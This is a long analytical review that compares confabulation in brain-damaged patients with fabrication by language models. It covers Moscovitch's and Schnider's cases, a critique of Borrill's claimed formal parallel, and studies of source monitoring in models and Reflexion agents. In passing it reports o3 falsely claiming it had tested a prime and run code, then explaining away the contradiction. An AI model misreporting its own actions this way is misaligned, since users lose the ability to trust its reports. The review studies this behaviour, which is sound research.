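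Schnider and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 1977, in which Mercer and colleagues put more pressure on patients. The examiners asked very difficult questions and noted which ones the patient answered with "I don't know". In a second session they asked those questions again, but told the patient that he had answered them the first time and that the examiner had forgotten to write the answers down. Some patients may still have invented answers, but those who confabulated more were no more likely to give an answer.

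Nahum and colleagues reopened the question in 2012 by comparing patients' momentary confabulations, measured with a questionnaire by Gianfranco Dalla Barba, with their answers to the invented questions. Among the 15 patients with both scores, the correlation was 0.69, which they took as some support for the old gap-filling idea. But it depends heavily on the man with the spy missions, who had the highest score on both measures. Without him, the correlation calculated from the individual scores in the paper is only about 0.3, too weak to mean much in 14 patients. Twenty of the 25 patients who saw the invented questions answered none of them.

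Dalla Barba's questionnaire, now usually called the Confabulation Battery, covers a patient's past, general knowledge, and sense of time and place. It also includes questions to which the normal answer is "I don't know". Confabulated answers to these questions were extremely rare in Nahum's study, but *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man, C, who gave a raised number of them when the questions were about his own life. He said, for instance, that he had worked the year before as an aircraft technician, a job he had held 30 years earlier.

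The most extreme case is LM, a 68-year-old man who had developed Korsakoff's syndrome after more than 30 years of heavy drinking. *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* (Dalla Barba and Decaix, 2009) reported that he consistently answered questions about his past that healthy people and most confabulators do not attempt. According to a news item of the same title (Medical Xpress, 2009), LM said he had spent March 13, 1985 in the Senart Forest, where he often used to go with his family. He also said he remembered wearing shorts and a T-shirt on the first day of summer in 1979. The researchers could not trace this tendency to any more basic deficit or unusual pattern of brain damage.

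LM had lived through 13 March 1985 and had plenty of real habits from which to build a likely day, whereas nobody has any material about Princess Lolita. This difference between the questions matters for models.

### Married for four months

Morris Moscovitch, a Canadian neuropsychologist, interviewed a 61-year-old patient, HW, in 1987. A haemorrhage and the operation that followed had left HW with widespread damage to both frontal lobes. He had been married to the same woman for over 30 years and had four adult children. Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, a book chapter from 1995, prints part of the conversation. The main steps were these:

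| What the interviewer asked | What HW answered |
|---|---|
| How long have you been married? | About four months |
| How many children do you have, and how old are they? | Four, with the eldest 32 and the youngest 22 (close to the truth) |
| How did you get them in four months? | He and his wife adopted them |
| Did you want to adopt them as soon as you married? | They had adopted two before the wedding |
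| How old were your parents at the wedding? | About 95 and 85 (both had died years earlier, in their 70s) |
| Were you never married when you were younger? | This is his second marriage, and the first was two years ago |
| How old were you then? | 50 |
| As a Catholic, wasn't it difficult to divorce? | The first marriage was invalid |

Moscovitch calls the first answer a primary confabulation. HW was answering a simple question honestly, and nothing in the conversation prompted him to say four months. Secondary confabulations are further false accounts that explain away inconsistencies in a primary one. HW could not have had four grown children within four months of marriage, so he said they were adopted. *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), which discusses a nearly identical case under the name Henry, defines a secondary confabulation as a further inaccurate claim that defends the first against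 a challenge.

Moscovitch accepts that a patient may produce secondary confabulations to reconcile conflicting beliefs or satisfy a listener, but a wish to fill a gap does not explain HW's original answer of four months.

Some of HW's answers don't fit clearly into either category. The ages he gave for his parents resolve no contradiction. The interviewer wanted a detail about a recent wedding, and HW supplied one that fit. This is elaboration, the clinical equivalent of giving the number of violinists. The second marriage is also ambiguous, because the interviewer had just raised the possibility that HW had married when he was younger. This was correct, but HW turned it into an additional marriage. When the interviewer asked his age, the new story immediately contradicted itself, because HW could not be 61 and have been 50 two years earlier.

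In a separate test, Moscovitch gave patients single words and asked for a detailed memory or historical event, prompting for more if an answer lacked detail. One confabulating patient responded to "Queen" with "Victoria" and, when prompted, added that Canada has a holiday named after her because she once did not want to go to school. Another responded to "Assassination" with a story in which David and Goliath held a contest to see whether a rifle shot as straight as a slingshot, and Goliath died by accident. The confabulating patients needed more prompting than the others, and about half of their responses contained confabulation. The chapter gives no separate counts of confabulations before and after a prompt, so it is unclear how many resulted from prompting.

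*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (2020) describes another patient who, like HW, repaired her story. A.R., a 77-year-old woman, began to recount journeys she had never made when she saw pictures of foreign cities. When doctors questioned her, she gave plausible explanations for discrepancies and for the lack of any photographs. Both reports are case descriptions, so they don't show how common such repairs are among confabulating patients.

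### What carries over to models

In an ordinary chat, a model writes only after the user sends a message, so all its fabrications are provoked in a trivial sense. Provoked and spontaneous confabulations are hard to tell apart even in patients. Schnider and colleagues note that examiners can never be sure they didn't provoke a confabulation, and that mere supervision might trigger one. It is more useful to ask whether the user requested the particular thing that turned out to be false. Someone who asks how many violinists took part has requested a number. The user who asked o3 for a prime had not asked whether it had tested the result, but o3 claimed that it had. Models therefore produce both requested and unrequested fabrications, and the clinical terms do not separate them well.

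When filling gaps, both models and patients seem to invent more about things they partly recognise than about things they don't know at all. Fan and colleagues found that models gave false answers more often about obscure real items than about invented ones. Moscovitch saw something similar when he questioned a patient about Toronto. The patient correctly located familiar landmarks and admitted that he did not know unfamiliar places, but he confabulated about places he only half recognised. A model asked about an obscure paper is in roughly the same position as LM was with 13 March 1985, because the subject is real and the model has related material but no record of the detail in question.

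This match rests on an informal test of one patient and a benchmark in two subject areas, so it needs a proper experiment before it can be treated with confidence. The patients are also much more willing than the models to leave gaps. According to Moscovitch, their most common error is to give no answer or a sparse one. On Kalai's short factual questions, GPT-5 gave about six wrong answers for every question it declined.

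Bonhoeffer's proposed motive does not carry over either, since nothing in the evidence suggests that models invent details to avoid embarrassment. A 1921 account by the psychiatrist Arnold Pick fits better. He compared confabulation to the way vision automatically fills in the eye's blind spot, with no motive. A model that has learned what sentences about studies look like can supply a sample size in a similarly automatic way. But Kalai and colleagues also trace guessing to scoring rules that reward it, and nothing in a patient's brain damage corresponds to those rules.

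Mercer's experiment would be easy to repeat with a model. In a new session, the user could ask for the sample size of the 2014 study and, if the model declined, claim that it had already given the number but the user had forgotten to write it down. Unlike Mercer's patients, the model could check the conversation and find no such answer. If it still supplied a number, it would be filling a gap only because the user said it had answered before. The user could also run the test with the model's fabricated first reply in the context, which would at least make it appear that the model had information about the study.

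Patients and o3 differ more clearly in the abilities they claim. HW correctly insisted that he could not repair a typewriter or a camera, despite prodding and strong suggestions to the contrary, but said he could change a tyre and explained how. Moscovitch predicts that patients should confabulate least about skills, because they can tell whether they have a skill without searching their memories. One of o3's most conspicuous fabrications was that it could run code on its own laptop. Transluce's researchers suggested that training with code tools had taught o3 to behave as if it still had them. On that explanation, the fabrication is more like a displaced habit, such as C's old job, than a failed memory search.

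Confabulations and fabrications are both usually plausible, but for different reasons. In the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review, less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre. One patient, MG, told a radiologist that he was in hospital because he had brought a friend to the neurology department, and the radiologist suspected nothing. A 67-year-old patient said that her illness had begun with a sore throat that kept her home from school and that her mother had called the doctor, which would have been an unremarkable account from a child. Such stories sound true because they are largely made up of things that were once true or often happened.

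The names Lindqvist and Marsh, by contrast, sound right because they are the kind of names that appear in citations, and they need not come from any real study. Some fabrications recombine real material, as when ChatGPT attributed an invented judicial opinion to real judges. But a doctor who knows the patient's history can often find the source of a confabulation in it, whereas a user has no similar record to check for the source of an invented sample size. Patients and models both produce plausible output, but this is weak evidence that the cause is the same.

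Confabulation in patients most resembles fabrication in models when it explains away a contradiction. A.R. gave doctors a reason for the missing photographs, much as o3 explained the absence of the correct prime when a user asked about the false one. Both answers protected the original story by explaining why the evidence was unavailable. HW did the same over several replies, and each explanation led to the next difficulty. Researchers could record whether a new fabrication only adds a detail or explains away a contradiction. MedBench v5's ratio for new explanations after a contradiction already measures part of this.

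The distinction would also clarify what a follow-up question does. Asking how many violinists took part invites the model to elaborate on the story, while pointing out that the named journal did not exist in 2014 invites it to repair the story but also gives it a chance to withdraw the study. An experiment that pooled both kinds of question could easily miss this difference.

HW, however, had to reconcile his claim of four months of marriage with something he correctly remembered, his grown children, while o3 faced a conflict when the user supplied the arithmetic. A closer match to HW would be a model that identified, without prompting, a conflict between its invented study and correct information it already had, and then invented a reason for the conflict. One model came close after wrongly identifying a satirical musical as *The Book of Mormon*, but it noted the contradiction and returned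 to its false answer without explaining the contradiction away.

Indifference is much harder to compare. HW laughed when the interviewer pointed out how strange his story was. Moscovitch writes that confabulating patients either cling to a story or readily abandon it, and show little concern in both cases. He also considers them unaware of their condition as a whole. But the woman who left her test session was regularly upset when staff told her that her children were grown up. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (2017) describes confabulators as feeling strongly that they are right and being very resistant to the truth.

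Models often apologise when corrected, but this is weak evidence of concern because developers train them on how to respond. Models and patients can be compared only on when they keep their answers and when they change them. Both do some of each, but in the FlipFlop and Gemma experiments the models' behaviour depended on the conditions in ways that indifference would not predict. Without similar experiments on patients, calling a model indifferent adds nothing to the observation that it sometimes changes its answer.

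Acting on a false belief separated the groups in Schnider's study, but a chatbot without tools cannot act. ChatGPT invented the *Varghese* opinion, and the lawyers acted on it. A model that can use other software could literally meet the criterion, for example by inventing a file name and then trying to open the file. The resemblance to patients would be closer if the model persisted. Moscovitch found that his patients' indifference gave way to stubbornness when a confabulation led to action, and that they were not always easy to stop. A model that dropped the idea after one error message would look more like somebody correcting a typing mistake. An experiment could count how often a model returns to a file it has invented after the software reports that the file does not exist.

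### The claim of a formal parallel

In February 2026 Paul Borrill made the boldest version of the comparison. According to Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, the parallel between hallucination in language models and confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome "is not metaphorical—it is formal". The paper is mainly about computer systems that record changes in the order they arrive and never check whether the result makes sense. An example is a file-storage service that keeps the latest version of a document and silently discards another person's edits. Borrill argues that language models and human memory share this fault. A model adds each token to the text and cannot take it back, and the brain of a Korsakoff patient fills gaps with stories that it never checks. The paper supports the parallel with a table, which in paraphrase runs as follows:

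| Property | Korsakoff confabulation | Model hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| How it arises | Filling gaps from general patterns | Predicting one token at a time |
| Order of processing | Forward only, with no review of past events | Forward only, with each token depending on earlier ones |
| Apparent certainty | The patient believes the memory | The output is fluent and confident |
| How errors come to light | A caregiver has to check | Somebody has to check the facts |
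| Root cause | Hippocampal damage prevents storage | The architecture has no checking step |

Borrill also calls the two isomorphic, which has a precise meaning. An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping between two systems that preserves how they work. Let U be the rule that takes a patient from one mental state to the next when a question arrives, and V the corresponding rule for a model. A mapping f is an isomorphism only if

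f(U(s, x)) = V(f(s), f(x))

for every state s and question x. In other words, translating the patient's next state into model terms must give the same result as translating the current state and the question first and letting the model proceed from there. Borrill does not define the states, the rules or the mapping, and reports no experiment on patients or models. What the paper offers instead is a list of four conditions that both systems are supposed to meet. Meeting the same description does not make two systems isomorphic. Chess and draughts are both games for two players on a chequered board, but you can't translate one into the other move by move.

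The four conditions are also too general to single out Korsakoff's syndrome. They require that changes go in one direction, that nothing checks them, that the system signals success anyway, and that it cannot detect the resulting errors. Borrill finds the same conditions in email, cloud storage and a method for moving data between computers. By this standard, a fabricated citation resembles a deleted email that reappears in the inbox as much as it resembles HW's confabulation about adopted children.

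The root cause in the table conflicts with much of the clinical evidence. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 cases of confabulation in which none of the patients had hippocampal lesions, and a further 28 patients whose hippocampi were normal. They report that patients with complete hippocampal damage on both sides have amnesia but do not confabulate, and that confabulators always keep at least part of a working hippocampus. One of Nahum's ten behaviourally spontaneous confabulators had damage to the inner temporal lobes on both sides, which contain the hippocampi, but the hippocampal damage may not have been complete. Confabulation also does not require a failure to store new information, since some of Schnider's confabulating patients recognised repeated pictures as well as healthy people did.

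Confabulation can also stop while Korsakoff's syndrome persists. Kopelman describes a receptionist, F, who confabulated profusely when she entered hospital. The confabulation disappeared within a month, but three months after her admission her memory was still severely impaired. If an inability to store memories were enough to cause confabulation, she should have continued to confabulate. The syndrome is also an odd choice for a formal comparison, because *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients* notes that there have been few systematic studies of confabulation in these patients.

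Other rows compare different things under one heading. One pairs a patient's belief, which is a state of mind, with the fluency of a model's text, which is present even when the model is right. Filling gaps from general patterns is one disputed theory of confabulation, and the invented questions gave it little support. The claim that only an outsider can find the errors is too strong for models, because GPT-4 in Zhang's experiment rejected most of its own false supporting claims in a fresh session, without any outside source of facts. HW also noticed problems in his own account. He corrected his age in his first answer and agreed that his story sounded strange.

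The entry about forward-only processing is the most accurate description of models. But a model that cannot erase what it has sent can still write a correction afterwards, or reason before answering. A more important problem is Borrill's conclusion that hallucination follows from the forward-only architecture rather than from training. Kalai and colleagues' hypothetical program is a counterexample, because it never hallucinates but could still write its stored answers and its "I don't know" one token at a time like any other model.

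Borrill's comparison is least helpful for the later turns of a conversation. Borrill likens every session with Claude to Sleeping Beauty, a character in a philosophical puzzle who wakes not knowing whether she has woken before. That describes a fresh session reasonably well, but by the third question about the violin study, the model has a word-for-word record of its first two answers. The woman who left Schnider's test session was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list of words at all. A closer clinical counterpart to a model mid-conversation would be an amnesic patient who reads a full transcript of the interview before each answer.

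## Source monitoring, or keeping track of where a statement came from

Psychologists use the term source monitoring for judging where a piece of information came from. An amnesic patient who read a transcript of his interview before each answer would know what he had already said, but he could not tell from the transcript whether he had remembered it, worked it out or made it up. A model that cannot judge this about its own earlier replies might build on the invented violin study just as it would on a real one. Some researchers explain confabulation in patients by failures of source monitoring, and two papers from 2026 look for similar failures in models.

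### How people work out where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the standard theory in *Source Monitoring*. People infer where a memory came from by its qualities, because memories are not labelled with their source. *Monitoring what is real*, a later study of these judgements, lists four kinds of quality: details of time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of mental work such as reasoning. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio.

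General knowledge also helps people judge where a memory came from. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a person remembers a conversation but decides she must have imagined it, because she has never met the other speaker.

Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that distinguishes what a person perceived from what they imagined or generated. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory and contextual detail, and memories of imagined events more traces of the thinking that produced them. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* (2023), a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, describes a higher-level process that combines both kinds of evidence into one judgement.

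These differences hold only on average, so judgments based on them can be wrong. Suppose that half of a witness's memories are real, and that 80% of the real ones and 20% of the imagined ones are vivid. A vivid memory then has an 80% chance of being real. Now suppose an interviewer asks the witness to picture the imagined scenes repeatedly, until 60% of the imagined memories are vivid. The chance that a vivid memory is real drops to 57% (0.8 ÷ 1.4), but a witness who trusts vividness as much as before will not notice the change.

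Johnson and colleagues also discuss the opposite mistake, cryptomnesia, in which people take someone else's idea for a new one of their own.

### Two other accounts of confabulation

Asaf Gilboa, Morris Moscovitch and colleagues proposed a broader explanation in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations* (2006). In their strategic retrieval account, a question brings some memories to mind automatically, and frontal parts of the brain direct any further search and check the results. The check starts with a quick feeling that a memory is right, and a slower comparison with other knowledge may follow. Patients confabulate when a wrong memory feels right and the slower comparison fails to catch it. HW, who said he had been married for four months, fits this description fairly well. He gave the figure readily, and agreed that it sounded strange after the interviewer brought up his grown children.

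Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, gives a narrower explanation for patients who act on false memories. One of them, a retired psychiatrist in hospital after a burst aneurysm, kept leaving therapy sessions to see patients of her own. Another, a young lawyer with brain inflammation, searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Both had sound memories of doing these things in the past. According to Schnider, they could no longer sense that a memory does not concern the present.

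Schnider places this ability in the rear, inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets. Apart from those with dementia or confusional states, all patients with a well-defined injury had damage there or in areas directly connected to it. The hippocampus was often undamaged but sometimes severely damaged, and Schnider rejects Dalla Barba and La Corte's claim that extensive hippocampal damage prevents confabulation.

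The filter seems to act before a person is aware of the memory. Schnider's group recorded brain activity while healthy people took its two-run picture test. Pictures familiar only from the first run produced a distinct response after 200 to 300 milliseconds, whereas signs of recognition appeared at 400 to 600 milliseconds. A patient without the early response would find an outdated memory just as convincing as a current one.

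Schnider thinks the filter grew out of a simpler ability called extinction, which lets an animal stop expecting a reward that no longer comes. To test this, his group had amnesic patients predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others but had more trouble switching when the target moved. The psychiatrist likewise kept going to look for her patients, though she never found any waiting.

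The three accounts predict different mistakes:

| Account | What fails | Mistakes it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Source monitoring | Inferring the origin of a memory from its qualities | The person reports something imagined, or only talked about, as something that happened |
| Strategic retrieval | Searching memory and checking the results | False statements about any subject, including general knowledge |
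| Reality filtering | Sensing that a memory does not concern the present | The person acts on an old habit or role as if it were current |

No single theory explains every case of confabulation. Schnider, citing work by Johnson's own group, points out that ordinary tests of source memory did not predict which patients would act on false memories. This counts against treating failed source monitoring as the cause of confabulation. But reality filtering cannot easily explain the patient who told Moscovitch that Goliath had died by accident in a shooting contest, since this was never part of anyone's past. Gilboa's group also found that confabulating patients made errors when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories. Some of the group's patients failed a test like Schnider's without confabulating, although Schnider considers his test very reliable at distinguishing patients who confabulate from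 those who don't.

Schnider observed that confabulating patients sometimes remember living through events they have only talked about. This is closer to a model's situation than the psychiatrist's behaviour is. He suggests that the brain stores an unfiltered thought again as a real event, which can then lead to further false statements.

### Healthy witnesses who had to invent answers

People without brain damage can also come to believe what they have made up. Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed this in 1998, using a method described in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (2023), a review of research on lying and memory. Children and adults watched a film clip and then answered questions about it in an interview. Some questions were about things that were not in the film, such as what someone had stolen when there had been no theft. One group had to answer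 every question, guessing where necessary, while the other was told not to guess. A week later, the participants said whether they had talked about each detail in the interview and whether they had seen it in the film.

For an invented detail, the correct answers are yes to the first question and no to the second. Participants of all ages said they had seen some of their own inventions in the film, and the children made this mistake more often than the adults. The participants who were free to skip questions rarely answered the ones about non-existent events, so those who had to answer presumably knew they were guessing. A week later, they still remembered the invented detail but no longer remembered where it came from.

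In *Inventing Stories* (2008), Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza made the task harder by requiring participants to make up whole events, with people, places and actions they had never seen. Participants strongly resisted, and a recognition test after one week found few false memories. Eight weeks after the interview, however, participants who described the film in their own words included their invented events nearly 50% of the time, and some of them had correctly rejected the same events at one week. The two tests differed in format as well as delay, but the result shows that a correct source judgement does not guarantee a correct one later.

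In a 2001 experiment by Zaragoza, Ackil and others, an interviewer told some witnesses that their invented answers were right. A week later, these witnesses had more false memories, and were more confident in them, than witnesses who had received neutral replies. A user who asks a chatbot how many violinists took part in a study it invented also implicitly treats that study as real.

Chrobak and Zaragoza found in 2013 that witnesses were especially likely to believe an invention later if it explained an outcome they had really seen. *Mechanisms of eyewitness suggestibility* later tested whether the same was true of suggestions in general. The 2013 finding could help explain why patients' repairs to their stories last. HW's claim that he and his wife had adopted their children, for example, explained something true.

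People do not seem especially attached to their own inventions, however. *Forced confabulation more strongly influences event memory if suggestions are other-generated* (Pezdek, Lam and Sperry, 2009) reports that suggestions from other people affected witnesses' memory more than those the witnesses had made up themselves. Kumaran's group found the opposite preference in Gemma 3 12B, which kept an answer presented as its own but not the same answer presented as another model's. The first experiment tested memory after a delay and the second tested a choice made with the answer in view, but together they are a reason not to assume that a model's preference for its own answers works like a witness's false memory.

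The witness experiments also measure whether people believe an old invention, not whether they add to it. A witness who reports the stolen item as real has not necessarily invented a hiding place for it. The witnesses' confusion takes days or weeks to develop, whereas a chatbot can give author names for its violin study within a minute of inventing it. If the same kind of failure occurs in a model, the model must lack information about where the claim came from almost from the start.

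### Two questions about an earlier statement

A person who remembers that a study found naps helpful can ask who told her about it and what that person was relying on. For a model, these questions need separate answers because the context bears on them very differently.

The context usually shows where a statement came from. Chat software puts markers around each message to show whether it came from the user, the model or a tool such as a search engine. When a user asks who ran the 2014 study, the text that first mentioned the study is marked as the model's own. These markers are source labels, which Johnson and colleagues say human memories lack.

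The label marking text as the model's can be false, because developers can write words into the model's side of the conversation. Nam and colleagues did this when they attributed wrong answers to models that had not given them. The label shows only whose turn the text appeared in.

A chatbot's reply may not record where its statements came from. For example, a model might copy one sentence from a web page, draw a second from thousands of training documents, and make up a third. If the reply cites no sources, the text doesn't show which sentence is which, either to a reader or to the model when it processes the reply in the next turn. The model may have noted in its hidden reasoning that the third was a guess, but some systems drop that reasoning between turns.

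People judge whether they experienced or imagined an event partly by the sensory detail in the memory, which tends to be poorer for imagined events. Detail is not much help in spotting a model's fabrications, because an invented sample size is as precise as a real one. If 80% of a model's accurate claims about studies contain an exact figure, and so do 80% of its fabrications, an exact figure doesn't change the odds that a claim is accurate.

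A model can still use general knowledge. It may have learned enough about sleep research for the names Lindqvist and Marsh to be unfamiliar. This would be like realising that you have never met the person in a remembered conversation. GPT-4 can reject most of its own false claims in a fresh session, which shows that such knowledge is sometimes available. But rejecting a claim this way only involves judging whether it is true, not identifying where it came from. Even that judgement may be impossible for an obscure subject about which the model has learned little.

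### A reality-monitoring test for models

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models a test that psychologists use with people. In half the trials, the model received a pair of related words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to come up with a second. It then had to say whether the second word was external (supplied by the user) or internal (produced by the model). The researchers tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama models.

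In the first experiment, the question about the source came straight after the word. All six models recognised their own words 100% of the time. The word and the request that produced it were still in the context, so this required little more than reading.

The models did less well on the words they were given. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, identified 94% of them when it did everything in one reply and 100% when the steps came in separate turns. The standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma got only 48% right in separate turns. This was partly because models sometimes failed to copy the word. When asked to do everything in one reply, the same Gemma model replaced 63% of the supplied words with something else. If a model replaces the user's word with its own and then calls it internal, it is in a sense correct, but the test counts this as an error. Copying errors were the strongest predictor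 of wrong source judgements in this experiment.

Copying errors were only part of the cause. With separate turns, the same Gemma model miscopied only 10% of the words, but it identified the source of just 54% of the words it copied correctly, compared with all of them when it worked in one reply.

The second experiment was closer to how psychologists test people. The models went through all ten or twenty word pairs before answering questions about the sources. In some conversations, they received feedback on each answer. The researchers ran 200 conversations for each combination of model, number of pairs and feedback condition, or 4,800 in total.

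| Condition | Own words attributed correctly | Supplied words attributed correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a delay, no feedback | 38% | 76% | 57% |
| After a delay, with feedback | 57% | 57% | 57% |

Without feedback, the models attributed most of their own words to the user. Ranjan and colleagues see this as support for the theory of Johnson and colleagues, under which information from outside should have richer detail and so be easier to identify. But a bias toward answering "external" could explain the figures more simply. The models gave that answer about 69% of the time across their own words and the user's. A model that answers "external" whenever it is unsure will do well on the user's words and badly on its own, without telling them apart.

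Psychologists separate these possibilities with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of the model's own words that it calls internal, and F is the share of supplied words that it wrongly calls internal. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. If a model answers "internal" equally often for both kinds of word, d′ is zero. In the table, H averages 38% and F averages 24%, so d′ is about 0.4, which is poor.

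Even this average overstates how well most of the models did. When the researchers calculated d′ for each conversation, it was close to zero for most models without feedback. Llama 3.3 was the clear exception, with a d′ of 2.0 after ten pairs and 1.6 after twenty. One 27-billion-parameter Gemma attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations. So the 76% for supplied words largely reflects a preference for one answer.

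Feedback evened out the two figures without raising their average, but its effects differed between models. After ten pairs, Llama 3.3 became slightly better at telling the sources apart, with a d′ of 2.3. The standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma dropped to a d′ of −0.95, which means it partly separated the two kinds of word but attached the wrong labels. Llama's confidence became misleading as its accuracy improved. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one only about 34% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

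The researchers ran the models in Ollama and left the context length at its default setting. Ollama discards old messages when a conversation exceeds the limit. If that happened, the models had to judge the source of words that were no longer in their context. Llama's good results suggest that the pairs were usually still there, though the defaults can differ between models. Repeating the experiment with a fixed limit, large enough to hold the whole conversation, would remove the doubt.

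The test is also harder than keeping track of who said what in a normal chat. The models had to repeat the supplied words, so their replies contained both those words and the ones they had generated themselves. To identify a word's source, a model had to check whether it also appeared in the user's message for that pair. The violin study, by contrast, first appears in the model's reply and is nowhere in the user's opening question, so the labels are enough to identify its source. The results show that several small and medium-sized open models lose track of sources when a task makes the labels ambiguous. They are much weaker evidence that a current leading model would mistake its own invented study for the user's.

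### Words put into a model's mouth

If a developer inserts text into a model's reply, the context still labels that text as the model's. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) to test whether Claude models can use anything besides the label to tell whether they wrote something. In one case, he gave the model a sentence about a crooked painting, asked for the first word that came to mind, and placed the unrelated word "bread" in its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically replied that the word was an accident.

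The model might have answered this way because bread has nothing to do with paintings. Lindsey therefore added a second version that kept the visible text the same but changed the model's internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with the word "bread", then added it to the model's processing of the text before the reply, as though the model had already been thinking about bread. The model then said more often that the word was its own, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it.

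The label and the wording were identical in both versions, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on its internal activity. This is closer to human source monitoring than anything in the word-pair test, because the model seems to compare what it said with what it had been about to say. Lindsey describes such abilities as unreliable and limited. The experiment does not show that the model has a general sense of its own intentions, because adding the pattern may just have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation better.

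For fabrications, the more important limit is that this check concerns only authorship. When a chatbot writes that sixty-four violinists took part, nobody has tampered with the reply, and the model's earlier activity did lead to the number. Comparing the reply with that activity would correctly show that the words were the model's own, but not whether they came from a source or a guess. Lindsey's experiment even suggests that a model can recognise a statement as intended and then invent the grounds for it.

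The inserted word was also odd enough to stand out. An experimenter could make the test more relevant by replacing "sixty-four" with "forty-six" in the violin conversation and asking the model whether it had meant to write that. Both numbers are equally plausible, so the model could detect the change only from a trace of its original computation. If it did, it could identify which number it had generated, but both numbers would still be invented.

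### Agents that store false accounts of their failures

The basis of a statement is easier to lose when software saves a model's conclusions without the evidence. Reflexion, a method from 2023, has an agent try a task, write a short account of what went wrong and read that account before trying again. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old records of agents that used this method with GPT-3.5 Turbo in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

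The agent wrote at least one account of a failure in 50 of 134 tasks. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the accounts after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 accounts from these 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its accounts were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulation showed it the correct task at the start of every attempt.

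Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation and trace the term to the idea of failed reality monitoring, in which people mistake something they generated for something they observed. The agent did give its own account more weight than the current task. But the researchers never asked it where the tomato came from. It could have correctly identified the account as its own and followed it anyway, because it was instructed to treat such accounts as useful lessons. The behaviour therefore suggests that the agent failed to check the basis of a statement, but gives no evidence that it was confused about who wrote it.

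Their measure is also broad, because it counts any account that does not name the target object as confabulated. "I should have opened the drawer first" would count even if it were true. This hardly matters for the tomato example, but it makes "0 of 121" less definite than it sounds.

Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, wiping the agent's memory before every attempt, to find out whether the false accounts had caused the failures. Two tasks that had taken 7 and 8 attempts with memory now succeeded on the first attempt. The other 14 still failed after ten attempts. The researchers conclude that the stored accounts did harm in two tasks and that the other 14 were beyond the agent's ability.

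Their figures make the second conclusion doubtful. They report that the original agent needed an average of 7.6 attempts to solve these 16 tasks, and their table lists fewer than ten attempts for 12 of them. This contradicts an entry in the same table, where the original agent solved none of the tasks within ten attempts. If the individual figures are correct, the agent with false accounts in its memory eventually solved several tasks that the agent without memory did not, so those tasks were not beyond it.

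The clearest improvement came from giving the agent evidence along with its memory. The researchers wrote a program that picked out failed actions and the simulation's responses, then added them to the instructions for writing the next account. The share of accounts that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and far fewer accounts repeated earlier ones. Part of that rise is unsurprising, since the new instructions also restated the task, which named the object. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, named the right object every time under the original method, although it too solved only two tasks. Mixing up the object therefore seems to have been a weakness of one old model, but GPT-4o mini's accounts still repeated themselves over half the time.

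The agent's persistence resembles that of the psychiatrist who kept going to see patients who were not there. Both held on to an expectation that repeatedly failed. However, the agent's mistake was a piece of text that the software showed it again before each attempt, and deleting that text corrected the mistake. The false beliefs of Schnider's patients came from old habits instead, and went away when the patients recovered the ability to filter memories.

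### Which failures could lead a model to elaborate

A chatbot might mistake its own violin study for something the user had said, then supply a sample size out of deference, much as Gemini and DeepSeek described film scenes that users had made up. This is possible, but it is an unlikely explanation for most elaborations, because the labels in an ordinary chat show who mentioned the study first. In Kumaran's experiment, Gemma held on only to answers presented as its own, so a chatbot that lost track of its authorship might instead be less likely to stay consistent. A model that had made this mistake should sometimes write "the study you mentioned", so transcripts would provide some evidence.

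The opposite mistake, in which a model treats the user's claim as its own, could make the model more persistent in defending a falsehood the user planted. This mistake cannot explain why a model adds to something it invented itself.

A failure of reality filtering doesn't lead to new details about the violin study either. Schnider's patients act on things that used to be true, but Lindqvist and Marsh never ran a study of violinists. An agent that carries notes from one task into another is more like these patients. In another of Dixit's tasks, the agent kept following a search route from a previous room layout, applying real information in the wrong place.

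Of these failures, losing track of what a statement was based on is the most plausible cause of elaboration. If nothing marks the 2014 study as a guess, the model may treat its own sentence as evidence, the shortcut Kumaran and colleagues proposed.

A researcher could test this by leaving the fabricated reply in the context and adding a short note on where the claim came from. One version would describe the claim as a guess, another would say it came from a search result, and a third would be an equally long note about something irrelevant. If the model fabricates further because it has lost track of the claim's source, it should invent a sample size less often after the first note than after the third. The note might also suggest that the user expects a retraction, so the experiment would need to attach the same notes to true claims.

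Strategic retrieval suggests a separate possibility, that the model could have caught the fabrication but did not check it. This explanation fits the experiments by Zhang's group and by Tsui, in which models let through errors that they could recognise in other conditions. This failure to check a claim's truth can occur even when the model has a perfect record of who said what.

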